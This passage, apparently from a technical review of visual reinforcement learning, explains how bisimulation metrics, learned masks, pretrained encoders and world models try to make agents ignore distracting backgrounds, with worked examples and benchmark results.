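d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ [ |r(s₁, a) − r(s₂, a)| + γ · W(P(· | s₁, a), P(· | s₂, a)) ].

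The first term compares the immediate rewards. W is the Wasserstein distance, or "earth mover's distance", between the two distributions of next states. If each distribution is a set of piles of earth, one on each possible next state, W is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where work is the weight of earth moved times the distance it travels. If one state leads to "upright" 90% of the time and "tipping" 10%, and another leads to each half the time, 0.4 of the earth has to move, so W is 0.4 times the distance between upright and tipping.

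The distance d appears on both sides of the equation, because W depends on how far apart the next states are. One can solve it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to a single solution.

Suppose that two states each lead only back to themselves, that their rewards are 0.2 apart and that γ is 0.9. The first rounds give distances of 0.2, 0.38 and 0.542. The final distance satisfies d = 0.2 + 0.9d, so

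d = 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.

If the two rewards are 0.5 and 0.7, the discounted returns are 5 and 7, which are also 2 apart. In general, the difference in return is never larger than the distance.

An agent in the same posture gets the same reward in front of a grey wall and a brick wall. Each next posture is also equally likely in front of both walls, so no probability has to be moved between different postures. The bisimulation distance between the two states therefore starts at 0 and stays at 0 with every update. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* proves this for any distractor that changes independently of the agent's body and actions and doesn't affect the reward.

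### A policy can bring the background back

The maximum over actions is hard to compute when actions are continuous. It also counts differences that follow from actions the agent would never take, which is why *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the original metric as overly pessimistic. In 2020, Pablo Samuel Castro introduced a version that considers only the current policy π:

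d_π(s₁, s₂) = |r_π(s₁) − r_π(s₂)| + γ · W(P_π(· | s₁), P_π(· | s₂)).

Here r_π is the average reward and P_π is the distribution of next states when the policy π chooses the action. This version is easier to learn, but it no longer guarantees that the representation ignores the background.

The toy walker from the start of this report shows why. When it tips, its policy braces 90% of the time in front of the grey wall but 10% of the time in front of bricks. If the wall stays the same throughout the episode and γ is 0.9, the on-policy distance between the two tipping images is about 4.9 out of a possible 10, while the original metric gives 0. An encoder that matched the on-policy metric perfectly would have to represent the wall, because this policy gets less reward in front of bricks.

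The distance shrinks to zero if the policy learns to act the same way in front of the grey wall and the brick wall, but even an optimal policy might not. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* gives a counterexample with two equally good actions, where one earns more now and the other earns more later. A policy that chooses one action in front of the grey wall and the other in front of the brick wall is optimal, but its immediate rewards differ, so the distance is not zero.

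### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the on-policy metric into a training loss for image encoders. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), takes a batch of recorded steps from memory and pairs each step with another from a shuffled copy of the batch. The loss for a pair is

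( ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ · W₂(P̂(z̄₁, a₁), P̂(z̄₂, a₂)) )².

- ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ is the current distance between the two representations, found by adding up the absolute differences between their components.
- |r₁ − r₂| is the difference between the two recorded rewards.
- P̂ is a learned dynamics model. From a representation and an action, it predicts the next representation as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, with a mean and a spread for each component.
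- W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for such distributions. It is the square root of the squared distance between the means plus the squared distance between the spreads.
- The bars over z₁ and z₂ mean that the program treats these copies as fixed, so this loss changes the encoder only through the first term.

Suppose two representations are 3 apart, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, and the predicted next representations are 2 apart. With γ = 0.99, the target distance is 0.2 + 0.99 · 2 = 2.18. The loss is (3 − 2.18)², or about 0.67, and the update moves the representations closer together.

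A background that stays in place is harder to remove. The same posture in front of two different still walls earns equal rewards, but its two representations might be 3 apart. If the dynamics model carries the difference between the walls forward, the predicted next representations could also be 3 apart. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is then 2.97 and the loss only 0.0009. Repeating the process brings the distance towards zero, but 37% of it is left after 100 full rounds. This calculation measures both distances in the same way, whereas DBC uses absolute differences for the representations and straight-line distance for the predictions, so its actual rate will differ.

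DBC trains its encoder on the metric loss, the critic's loss, and the dynamics model's error in predicting the next representation. Predicting the next representation is called self-prediction, and it mattered a great deal in later comparisons.

#### Videos and a simulated highway

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine control-suite tasks, including walking, with three backgrounds: the usual plain one, drifting coloured circles, and natural videos from Kinetics. SLAC, which learns by reconstructing its images, generally did best with the plain background. With natural videos, DBC did substantially better than SLAC and than versions of DBC that replaced the metric loss with reconstruction or a contrastive loss.

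Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent with the drifting circles and tested it zero-shot on videos, which is harder than testing on new clips of a familiar kind. It still performed well. They also reused an encoder trained on walking to learn new policies for standing and running, which depend on much the same features of the body. They point out that this encoder would not help with picking up objects, because objects don't affect the walking reward and so the encoder isn't trained to represent them.

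For more realistic images, they used CARLA, a driving simulator. The car had 1,000 steps to get as far as possible along a highway with 20 other vehicles. Its reward was the distance travelled, minus penalties for collisions and steering. Five roof cameras gave it a 300-degree view, in which clouds, shadows and the position of the sun were irrelevant. The results after 100,000 training steps were as follows:

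| Method | Episodes reaching 100 m | Mean distance | Crash intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 12% | 123 m | 4,604 |
| DeepMDP | 17% | 107 m | 1,958 |
| DBC | 24% | 179 m | 2,673 |

DBC drove farthest, but it failed to cover 100 metres in three episodes out of four. It also crashed harder than DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict rewards and the next representation, without a metric loss. The experiment used only three random seeds.

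DBC has not kept its early lead. When Freed and colleagues reran it on the Distracting Control Suite, with camera and colour changes as well as videos, it averaged 68 over the six tasks and scored 29 on walking. CURL averaged 391 under the easy distractions. DBC uses no augmentation, so CURL's crops may explain part of the difference.

### Collapse, explosion and model error

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, explain several ways in which DBC can fail.

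The representation can collapse when rewards are rare. Suppose an agent has to swing a pole upright and gets no reward until the pole is nearly vertical. Early in training the pole never gets that high, so every reward is zero and so is the on-policy distance between any two states. An encoder that matches this distance gives every image the same representation. The policy then cannot distinguish a hanging pole from a rising one, which makes the reward harder to find. The original metric doesn't have this problem, because it also covers actions that would earn the reward.

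Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that if the physics is deterministic and states are drawn from the policy's long-run behaviour, the average on-policy bisimulation distance between states equals their average difference in reward divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the average distance is 100 times the average reward difference, so the representation has little structure when the reward hardly varies.

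Learned distances can also grow far too large. The true distance can never exceed the range of the rewards divided by 1 − γ, but nothing in DBC's loss keeps the learned distance within this limit. If the dynamics model always places the next representations 2% further apart than the current ones, and γ is 0.99, each round multiplies the distance by 1.02 · 0.99, or about 1.0098. After 1,000 rounds, the distance is about 17,000 times as large. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong observed such growth in a version of Cartpole (a cart balancing a pole) with very rare rewards, on which DBC diverged.

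Smaller model errors also matter. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100. Under the paper's bound, an error of 0.01 in the predicted distribution of next states allows an error of up to 198 in the estimated return. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show that DBC is usually this inaccurate. But the bound gives no useful guarantee unless the model is almost perfect. A smaller discount inside the metric reduces the effect of model error but ignores some long-term differences. It worked surprisingly well in the paper's experiments.

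Their main remedy for explosion is to shorten any representation whose length exceeds half the largest possible distance. To prevent collapse, they add a reward for reaching states that the dynamics model predicts badly, which encourages exploration. Like CoRe, their method trains the encoder to predict which action led from one state to the next, which should preserve information about the body.

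With these changes, the method learned sparse-reward tasks on which DBC failed, including an image-based pole task with background videos. Its advantage over plain SAC was much smaller. It learned only slightly faster than SAC on two image-based tasks with background videos, and scored a little lower on the clean running task.

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) addresses collapse by using predicted rewards instead of recorded ones. It proves that if the prediction errors vary, the distances do not all shrink to zero, which rules out total collapse. But two states whose predicted rewards differ only by random error may not differ in any way that matters to the task.

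### MICo, SimSR and RAP

Later methods changed how the agent estimates the distance. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* describes three of them in a common notation.

MICo, from 2021, replaces the Wasserstein distance between next-state distributions with a simpler average. It draws one next state independently from each distribution and averages the distance between them. Recorded steps provide these draws, so MICo needs no dynamics model. However, a state can have a positive distance from itself. If a state leads with equal probability to two others that are 2 apart, two independent draws differ half the time, so their average distance is at least 1. With γ = 0.9, the state is then at least 0.9 from itself, whereas the Wasserstein distance would give 0. Two images of the same posture in front of different walls can also have a positive distance between them for this reason, so MICo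 does not generally guarantee that the representation ignores the background.

SimSR (2022) scales every representation to length 1 and measures distance by angle, which makes the distance from an image to itself exactly 0. It draws next states from a learned dynamics model. Using angles also prevents explosion, since the distance cannot exceed 2. However, the true distance is often larger than 2. For example, two states that each lead only back to themselves, with rewards that differ by 0.2, are 20 apart when γ is 0.99, which no encoder of this kind can represent.

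RAP (2022) corrects an error in DBC's reward term. The on-policy metric compares average rewards, but DBC compares single recorded ones. Suppose a policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability in each of two states. The average rewards are equal, yet two recorded rewards differ half the time. RAP averages the squared difference, which is 0.5 here, and subtracts the variances of the two rewards, which are 0.25 each, to get the correct value of 0.

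### What the metric loss adds

Each of these methods combines the metric loss with other changes, so a better score may not come from the metric. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* is the most thorough attempt to separate the effects. It compares DBC, MICo, SimSR, RAP and DBC-normed, which keeps Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's length limit but leaves out their extra reward and action prediction. Its baselines, SAC and DeepMDP, have no metric loss.

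The study covers 20 tasks in which the agent receives positions and velocities mixed with random noise, and 14 in which it receives images. Varying the type of noise and background gives 370 configurations. Agents trained for about two million steps, with 12 seeds for each state-based configuration and five for each image-based one.

In the image tasks, RAP performed best overall and DBC worst, while SAC and DeepMDP were competitive with the metric methods. But RAP's success is weak evidence for metric learning. The study used the settings from RAP's published code, which give the angle between two representations a weight of one millionth in the distance. According to the appendix, this almost disables metric learning. RAP also used different learning rates and a larger representation than most of the other methods.

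Comparing DeepMDP with DBC tests the metric loss more directly. In this study, both use the same networks, reward prediction and self-prediction, but only DBC adds the metric loss. DBC did worse, which suggests that the loss didn't help. According to the study, Tomar and colleagues had already found in 2021 that a baseline much like DeepMDP outperformed DBC on six image tasks with distractors.

#### Normalization and self-prediction

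Layer normalization rescales the components of each representation so that they have a standard average and spread. In the image tasks, nearly all the encoders already used it, and removing it lowered the scores of every method substantially. The state-based encoders did not have it by default, so the study added it on six tasks that ranged from easy to hard. The table gives the mean score over those six tasks:

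| Method | Metric loss | Self-prediction | Without layer normalization | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | yes | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | no | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | yes | 776 | 772 |

When DeepMDP lacks layer normalization, SimSR scores more than twice as high, which seems to show the benefit of a good metric. With layer normalization, DeepMDP scores slightly higher than SimSR, which already normalized its representations. Removing self-prediction from SimSR also greatly reduced its performance. Most of SimSR's apparent advantage therefore came from components that work without a metric.

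#### Training an encoder on the metric alone

Returns do not directly show whether an encoder ignores noise, so the study also measures a "denoising factor". Let P be the average distance between representations of the same task state with different noise, and N the average distance between representations of randomly chosen observations. The denoising factor is

(N − P) / (N + P).

The measure is 1 if noise has no effect on the representation, and 0 if changing only the noise moves the representation as far as choosing another observation at random would. With P = 1 and N = 3, it is 0.5.

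To isolate the effect of the metric loss, the study trained a separate encoder on that loss alone. A SAC agent with its own encoder chose the actions and collected the data, so the quality of the separate encoder's representation could not affect which states appeared. The metric loss removed some noise, but self-prediction alone removed more. Layer normalization helped self-prediction substantially and the metric losses only modestly. Training the separate encoder on both losses generally brought no improvement over self-prediction alone.

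These isolated tests used six state-based tasks and no images, so they do not measure how well a metric loss alone would remove a video background. The study also measured all denoising factors with straight-line distance, although MICo, SimSR and RAP train their encoders with distances based on angles. It used mostly published settings, so more tuning might improve some of the metric methods. Still, the case for metric learning depends on a benefit over self-prediction with the same normalization, and this study found almost none.

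#### Grouping states without a distance

Freed and colleagues return to the original idea of grouping equivalent states, without trying to match a distance. Their method, VIBES, trains a world model whose representation must predict the reward. It also compares two predictions of the next representation, one made from only the current representation and action, and the other from the full history of images and actions. If the second is better, the encoder has discarded information needed for the prediction, and the loss trains it to keep that information.

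VIBES averaged 701 on the distracting tasks where DBC averaged 68. The second-best method, the world model HRSSM, averaged 599. Without the comparison of predictions, VIBES still scored 606, so a model trained mainly to predict rewards and its own next representation matched HRSSM. This fits the 2025 study's finding about self-prediction, although the 95-point drop suggests that the comparison also helps.

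Freed and colleagues also measured how much the background still affected the representation. In a robot task with 88 indoor scenes as backgrounds, they found the five most similar representations from other episodes for each image. Under VIBES, 8% of these neighbours had the same background as the image, compared with 41% under the reconstruction-based DreamerV3 and about 1% expected for an encoder that ignored the background. Yet the two methods' returns on the task did not differ significantly. When backgrounds vary in training, an agent can evidently do well even if its representation still contains a lot of information about them.

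### Backgrounds that never appear in training

The exact metric gives a distance of 0 between two images of the same posture, one in front of a grey wall and one in front of bricks, even if the agent has never seen bricks. The training loss is a much weaker constraint because it applies only to pairs of images in the agent's memory. If every training image has a grey wall, the loss does not constrain how the encoder represents bricks. As in the earlier two-number example, if a background feature was always zero in training, its weight stays at its random starting value. The metric loss can therefore be zero even when a new wall changes the representation of the same posture.

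Zhang and colleagues prove that a bisimulation representation keeps only the features that influence present or future reward, and they conclude that it should be robust to changes in anything else. This argument holds only if the encoder also matches the metric on the changed images. Their encoder did transfer from backgrounds of drifting circles to videos, but that is an experimental result about how the network extrapolated, and the theory does not guarantee the same for other backgrounds.

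*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* found that this extrapolation often fails. All seven methods struggled when trained with still images as backgrounds and tested on new ones. They did better when trained on videos, which provide more variation, and tested on new videos. Performance dropped more with coloured videos than with greyscale ones, where even plain SAC lost little. The good scores that earlier papers reported on unseen greyscale videos are therefore weak evidence that the metric was needed.

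Freed and colleagues state the limitation explicitly for VIBES. Their proof that the best possible encoder groups states correctly assumes that prediction can be exact and that the training data covers all histories and actions. Histories include the images, so an unseen background violates the coverage assumption. Even with complete data, an encoder that kept every detail of the background would satisfy the theorem, since it would lose nothing needed for prediction. VIBES relies on a small, slightly noisy representation to remove detail that prediction doesn't need, but no theorem in the paper guarantees that this removes the background.

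## Do learned masks or pretrained image encoders help?

None of the methods so far ensures that an encoder ignores a background it has never processed. A learned mask darkens the background before the image reaches the encoder. A pretrained encoder is trained on a large collection of photographs and then frozen, so training the agent in one plain scene cannot make the encoder specific to that scene. Both approaches have raised scores on unseen video backgrounds, but neither works across all tasks and kinds of visual change.

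### MaDi: a mask learned from reward

*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) puts a small network called the Masker in front of the encoder. The Masker outputs a number m between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and MaDi multiplies the pixel's red, green and blue values by m, so m = 1 leaves the pixel unchanged and m = 0 turns it black. The actor and critic receive only the masked image, both in training and at test time.

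The Masker has three convolutional layers with about 10,000 weights, which adds 0.2% to the size of the agent. The critic's loss trains the critic, the encoder and the Masker together, without labels or a separate loss for the Masker.

If MaDi's Masker hides the walker's legs, the critic can no longer infer the posture, its loss rises, and training makes the legs visible again. A constant grey wall doesn't make Q-values harder to predict, so on its own it gives the Masker no training signal to hide or show it. That signal comes from augmentation, which trains the Masker to darken the wall. MaDi builds on SVEA with overlays, so a wall pixel with value 0.5 ends up anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the photograph, while the target stays the same. With a mask value of m = 0.1, the pixel varies only between 0.025 and 0.075, which reduces the irrelevant variation in the critic's input.

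The mask barely helped without overlays, with MaDi averaging 183 over six tasks on the hard video test, compared with 175 for plain SAC. The table gives average scores with overlays, after 500,000 training steps in clean scenes. The last column gives zero-shot scores on the easiest setting of the Distracting Control Suite, where the camera and colours also change.

| Method | Training scene | Easy videos | Hard videos | Distracting Control Suite |
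|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 642 | 563 | 175 | 195 |
| DrQ | 891 | 763 | 179 | 297 |
| SVEA | 875 | 845 | 481 | 363 |
| SGQN | 789 | 778 | 626 | 473 |
| MaDi | 865 | 863 | 664 | 459 |

On hard videos, MaDi scored significantly higher than every other method on three tasks and significantly lower than SGQN, a method based on saliency maps, on two, including walking (504 against 718). MaDi kept 77% of its average training score on the hard videos, SGQN 79% and SVEA 55%. The two masking methods therefore protect about equally well against distracting videos, and MaDi's average is higher because it learns the clean tasks better.

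#### A test on a real robot arm

Grooten and colleagues also tested MaDi on a UR5, an industrial robot arm, with a camera on its tip. A red circle appears somewhere on a monitor, and the reward grows as the circle gets larger and more central in the camera's view. The agents received the angles and speeds of the joints as well as the images. They trained for 100,000 steps with a white background, then had to find the circle while one of five videos played behind it. The table gives the average reward per step in the last tenth of each episode, when the arm should have reached the circle.

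| Method | White background | Video background |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.38 | 0.32 |
| RAD | 1.32 | 0.24 |
| SVEA | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| MaDi | 1.95 | 0.74 |

On the real robot, MaDi did best with both the white background and the video backgrounds, but it kept only 38% of its reward when the videos appeared, while SVEA kept 40%. By this measure, the mask gave no extra protection. MaDi already led SVEA with the white background.

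The videos also contained no strong reds, because the program calculates the reward from the red pixels in the image. This keeps the reward accurate, but it means the Masker was not tested on the hardest case, in which something in the background has the same colour as the target. Grooten and colleagues leave that case to future work.

#### How a mask can fail

An unfamiliar background could mislead the Masker because its three layers of 3 by 3 filters base each output on only a 7 by 7 pixel patch of the 84 by 84 image. The output can depend on the colours and edges in that patch, but the patch is too small to show whether something that looks like a leg belongs to a body. A video with similar colours and textures may therefore pass through the mask.

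A mask can also hide the agent's body. Grooten and colleagues tried an augmentation called splice, which uses colour thresholds chosen by hand for the environment. It often gave clearer masks and raised the average score on hard videos from 664 to 751, but occasionally the mask turned completely black, so the actor received no visual information. They do not know the cause, but a black mask is hard to reverse because the Masker ends in a sigmoid function. Its slope is m(1 − m), where m is the mask value, so the training signal passing through it is about 250 times weaker at m = 0.001 than at m = 0.5.

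The choice of augmentation matters as much for MaDi as it did for SVEA. On the Distracting Control Suite, the splice augmentation lowered MaDi's average from 459 to 313. With random convolution, MaDi averaged 156 on hard videos, less than plain SAC.

All of these agents trained in clean scenes. In preliminary experiments, Grooten and colleagues trained agents directly on scenes with video backgrounds, and none of their algorithms learned well. They suggest that an agent may need some clean images to learn an adequate policy before it can learn to deal with distractions.

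### SGQN: relying on the pixels that move the Q-value

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) take their mask from the critic in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*. They build a saliency map by computing how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the Q-value. The mask M keeps the pixels with the highest saliency and sets all others to zero. When Grooten and colleagues reran the method, they kept the top 5% of pixels (about 350 in an 84 by 84 frame) for large bodies such as the walker and the top 2% for small ones, so the user needs some idea of how much of the image the body fills.

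SGQN (saliency-guided Q-networks) adds two losses to SAC. The consistency loss compares the critic's output for the full image and the masked image:

(Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²,

where ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. If the critic outputs 80 for the full image and 60 for the masked one, the loss is 400. The critic can reduce it by depending less on the pixels that the mask removes.

For the other loss, the program overlays a photograph on the image, and an extra network has to predict the original image's mask from the encoder's output. The encoder therefore has to preserve information about where the important pixels are, even when the photograph partly covers them. Unlike MaDi, SGQN applies no mask when the agent acts, so a bad mask can't hide anything from the agent at test time.

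Bertoin and colleagues tested the two losses separately on five tasks:

| Version | Training scene | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN, both losses | 938 | 906 | 747 |

On hard videos, using both losses together produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. Bertoin and colleagues argue that the losses reinforce each other, because the consistency loss sharpens the saliency maps, which makes them better targets for the mask prediction.

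Without overlays, SGQN's consistency loss nearly tripled the score on hard videos, while MaDi gained almost nothing. One likely reason is that SGQN's masked image is itself an altered training image, with most of the scene blacked out.

The size of SGQN's advantage is less certain. It beat SVEA by 280 points on hard videos in the original experiments, but by about 150 points on the same five tasks in reruns by Grooten and colleagues. SVEA's average hardly changed, but SGQN's fell from 748 to 611. Some SGQN runs apparently failed even in the training scene, where its average for the standing task was only 694. SGQN also makes the agent about 25% larger and needs extra computation for the saliency maps.

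Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes reasonably good saliency maps early in training. If the critic starts by relying on the wrong pixels, the consistency loss trains it to rely on them even more. This could happen with the *Sonic* agents described earlier, whose saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard. A mask based on those maps would keep the scoreboard, and the loss would stay low as long as the scoreboard predicted the return. The control suite's clean scenes contain no such misleading feature, so its tests can't reveal this weakness.

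### PIE-G: an encoder trained on photographs

Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, replace the agent's encoder with ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network. It has already learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. Their method, PIE-G, works as follows:

1. Pass each frame separately through the early part of the network, up to the second of its four main blocks (the paper calls them layers).
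2. Combine the results for the stacked frames and compress them with one new, trainable layer.
3. Train this layer, the actor and the critic with DrQ-v2, a successor to DrQ, and with strong augmentation in the style of SVEA.
4. Leave the weights of the pretrained network unchanged throughout.

PIE-G's performance depends heavily on which encoder block it uses. In recoloured walking scenes, it scored 840, 884 and 845 with the first three blocks but only 306 with the fourth. Early blocks preserve edges and outlines, which show where the walker's legs are. The last block produces abstract features that help to identify objects but apparently lose much of the detail needed for control.

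PIE-G also changes how the network normalizes its features. Batch normalization subtracts a feature's average and divides by its spread, and networks normally use the averages from training. PIE-G recalculates them from the test images. If a feature has an average of 2 and a spread of 1 in front of the grey wall, and a bright background adds 3 to it everywhere, a value of 3 becomes 6. Its normalized value jumps from 1 to 4 with the old average, but stays at 1 with the new average of 5. Recalculating the averages improved scores in the hardest tests. It requires no rewards and changes no weights, but it does use data from the test scene, which the strict definition of zero-shot testing excludes.

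PIE-G averaged 593 to SVEA's 408 on six tasks with hard videos, but the two were about level on easy videos, at 744 and 748. The gains also varied by task. PIE-G more than doubled SVEA's score for spinning an object with a robot finger, from 335 to 762, but barely improved on it for swinging up a pole or standing.

#### What freezing gains and loses

Freezing a pretrained encoder keeps it from fitting too narrowly to the training scene. When Yuan and colleagues let reinforcement learning adjust the pretrained weights, the walking score on hard videos fell from 600 to 455 and the standing score from 852 to 771. By adapting to images of one clean scene, the encoder lost some of what it had learned from varied photographs.

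The disadvantage is that the encoder can't learn features the task needs if it didn't already learn them from the photographs. Its performance also depends on which images it was trained on. On hard walking videos, PIE-G scored 600 with ImageNet and 615 with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions from the internet. With Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of daily life, it scored 441. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower score to the difference in viewpoint.

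A frozen encoder still responds to the background. For the same posture in front of two backgrounds, the feature maps from PIE-G's frozen encoder differed about half as much as SVEA's. In a simulated robot task, PIE-G closed a drawer in 99% of clean trials and 95% with a metal texture, but only 59% with a wooden one.

### RL-ViGen: no method leads throughout

Masks and pretrained encoders both did well on the control suite, where a single body is in the middle of the picture. *RL-ViGen* tests how far such results carry over to walking robots, robot arms at a table, driving, indoor navigation and a robot hand with many joints. Yuan and colleagues retrained all the methods in one codebase because earlier comparisons had used different learning algorithms and settings. PIE-G, one of the methods compared, has the same first author as the benchmark.

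The results depended on both the task and the type of change. (SRM in the table is spectrum random masking, the augmentation that removes spatial frequencies.)

| Change at test time | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance and lighting | Indoor navigation | PIE-G best, SGQN ineffective |
| Weather and lighting | Driving | SRM best |
| Appearance and lighting | Robot hand | PIE-G strongest, especially at the hard level |
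| Camera view | Robot hand | PIE-G and SGQN lead after small changes, only SGQN copes with large ones |
| Road layout | Driving | All methods poor |
| Different robot arm | Table-top tasks | All methods poor |

The last two rows go beyond visual shifts, since a roundabout or a new arm changes the task as well as the picture.

SGQN's failure in navigation fits the way it works. In the control suite, the relevant pixels form one compact body, but a first-person view has no such body, and useful information may be anywhere in the image. The benchmark paper similarly suggests that PIE-G does worse in driving because ImageNet photographs are rich in fine detail and a dark road at night is not, whereas SRM trains agents on images with some frequencies missing. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test them separately.

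DrQ's performance also held up to some degree in new weather, although the method isn't designed to handle visual changes. Yuan and colleagues suspect that its policy had collapsed to nearly the same actions for every image. If so, the small drop in performance is another case of a policy seeming robust because it hardly uses the image.

### DMC-VB: when the distractors are already in the data

PIE-G's agents trained in clean scenes. *DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) studied pretrained representations when the training images already contain distractors. Its agents learn offline from million-step datasets, recorded from other agents of varying skill. The dynamic version has a video background, a moving camera and altered body colours. The tests use new distractors of the same kinds.

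The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains the encoder and policy together to reproduce the recorded actions. Ortiz and colleagues compared it with agents that used frozen, pretrained encoders. One encoder had been trained to infer the action that led from one image to the next, a task called inverse dynamics. Another was DINO, a general-purpose network that others had trained on unlabelled photographs. The recordings also include positions and velocities, so a policy cloned from those states shows what an agent could achieve with perfect perception.

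The table gives returns for agents that learned from expert recordings:

| Method | Distractors | Walker | Cheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from states | irrelevant | 960 | 890 | 780 |
| Cloning from pixels | none | 948 | 861 | 587 |
| Cloning from pixels | moving | 913 | 329 | 82 |
| Inverse dynamics, then cloning | moving | 883 | 250 | 61 |
| DINO, then cloning | none | 594 | 254 | 36 |
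| DINO, then cloning | moving | 33 | 120 | 9 |

None of the pretrained encoders improved on plain cloning. With moving distractors, the gap between learning from states and learning from pixels was 47 points for the walker but about 560 for the cheetah and 700 for the humanoid, a human-like figure with many joints. The walker, which much of this research relies on, is therefore a poor guide to how well these methods work on bodies that are harder to control.

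DINO's failure is weaker evidence against pretrained encoders than it looks. DINO expects images of 224 by 224 pixels, and Ortiz and colleagues added a border to their 64 by 64 images to reach this size, so the scene filled only about 8% of the input. DINO also did badly without any distractors, so the background can't be the main cause. Such technical choices can matter a lot, as PIE-G's score fell from 884 to 306 when it used the wrong block.

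Freezing might help in PIE-G's setting and hurt in this one because only this one varies the backgrounds during training. In a clean scene, further training can only fit the encoder more closely to a single background. When the backgrounds vary, further training can teach the encoder to discard them, and freezing prevents this. Ortiz and colleagues found signs of such learning when they trained separate networks to reconstruct the original images and states from each representation. The representations learned by plain cloning and inverse dynamics had lost the background and body colour but kept the most information about the state.

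However, the encoder accounts for only part of the gap to the state-based agents. With moving distractors, the humanoid scored 82 after learning from expert recordings and 238 after learning from a policy about half as good. The cheetah also did better when it learned from the weaker policy, scoring 417 instead of 329. Ortiz and colleagues think this is because the weaker policies visited a wider range of situations, which makes the agent less prone to compounding errors.

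Pretraining did help when expert recordings were scarce. Ortiz and colleagues trained encoders on a large set of recordings from poor and middling policies, then trained the policy on only 20 expert episodes. This worked better than learning from the 20 episodes alone, particularly with distractors, and better than cloning both sets together, which also teaches the policy to copy bad actions. The useful pretraining data in this case were images of the same body with the same kinds of distractors, which general photographs don't provide.

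## Do world models cope better or worse?

A world model predicts how its own representations and rewards will change as the agent acts. Learning or planning from these predictions usually reduces the number of steps the agent needs to take in the environment. But visual changes can harm world models in two additional ways. A model that learns by reconstructing images also has to reproduce any background that moves during training. If the background first changes at test time, an error in encoding one image carries over into every prediction made from that encoding.

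### Capacity spent on the background

In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained the world model Dreamer at half, normal and double size to make a simulated cheetah run. With a plain background, size hardly mattered. With a complex background, all three versions did much worse, but the larger ones did better than the smaller ones. The cheetah and its task were the same in both scenes, so Fu and colleagues conclude that the background was using up most of the model's capacity.

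The training loss helps to explain this. In the version that Fu and colleagues use, an error of e in a pixel value or in the predicted reward adds e²/2 to the loss. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so an error of 0.1 in each adds about 61. An error of 1 in the predicted reward, which is the reward's full range in the control suite, adds only 0.5. If the body covers 5% of the image, 95% of the 61 comes from the background.

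Dreamer's failure in the tests by Deng and colleagues showed that giving the reward more weight is not enough. Fu and colleagues point out that a model trained on reward alone can also learn too little. For example, the position of a humanoid's centre of mass may be enough to predict its reward, but choosing its next action may require knowing its whole posture.

### Errors that feed into later predictions

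TD-MPC2, a 2024 world model that doesn't reconstruct images, encodes the current observation and then searches for a good plan. With the settings in *VIGOR*, it considers 512 sequences of three actions at a time. For each sequence, it predicts the next representation and uses that to predict the one after. Predicted rewards and Q-values guide the search, which runs for six rounds. The agent then carries out only the first action of the best plan.

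TD-MPC2 makes a new plan from a fresh image at every step, so an error can grow over at most three predictions before the agent replans. In a hypothetical case where a new wall shifts the representation by 0.1 and each prediction multiplies the error by 1.5, the error would be 0.34 after three predictions and 5.8 after ten.

DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, simulates future steps only during training. At test time, its actor chooses an action directly from the current internal state. But this state combines the latest image with a summary of earlier ones, so an error in one frame can still affect later actions.

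### Separating relevant from irrelevant content

Fu and colleagues' method, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), addresses distractors that are present during training. It trains two world models side by side: a task model with state s⁺ and a distractor model with state s⁻. Training has four parts:

- The two models reconstruct the image together. Each outputs a complete picture, ô⁺ or ô⁻, and a learned mask M blends them pixel by pixel: ô = M ⊙ ô⁺ + (1 − M) ⊙ ô⁻.
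- The task model learns to predict the reward.
- A separate network tries to predict the reward from s⁻, and the distractor model learns to make it fail. This removes information about the reward from s⁻.
- The distractor model also learns to reconstruct the whole image by itself. Otherwise it could represent nothing and leave the task model to reproduce everything.

The policy uses only s⁺. If the task model outputs 0.2 for a wall pixel, the distractor model outputs 0.7, and M, the weight on the task model's output, is 0.1, the blended value is 0.02 + 0.63 = 0.65. Even large errors in the task model's output for the wall have little effect on the blended value, which leaves the task model more capacity for the body.

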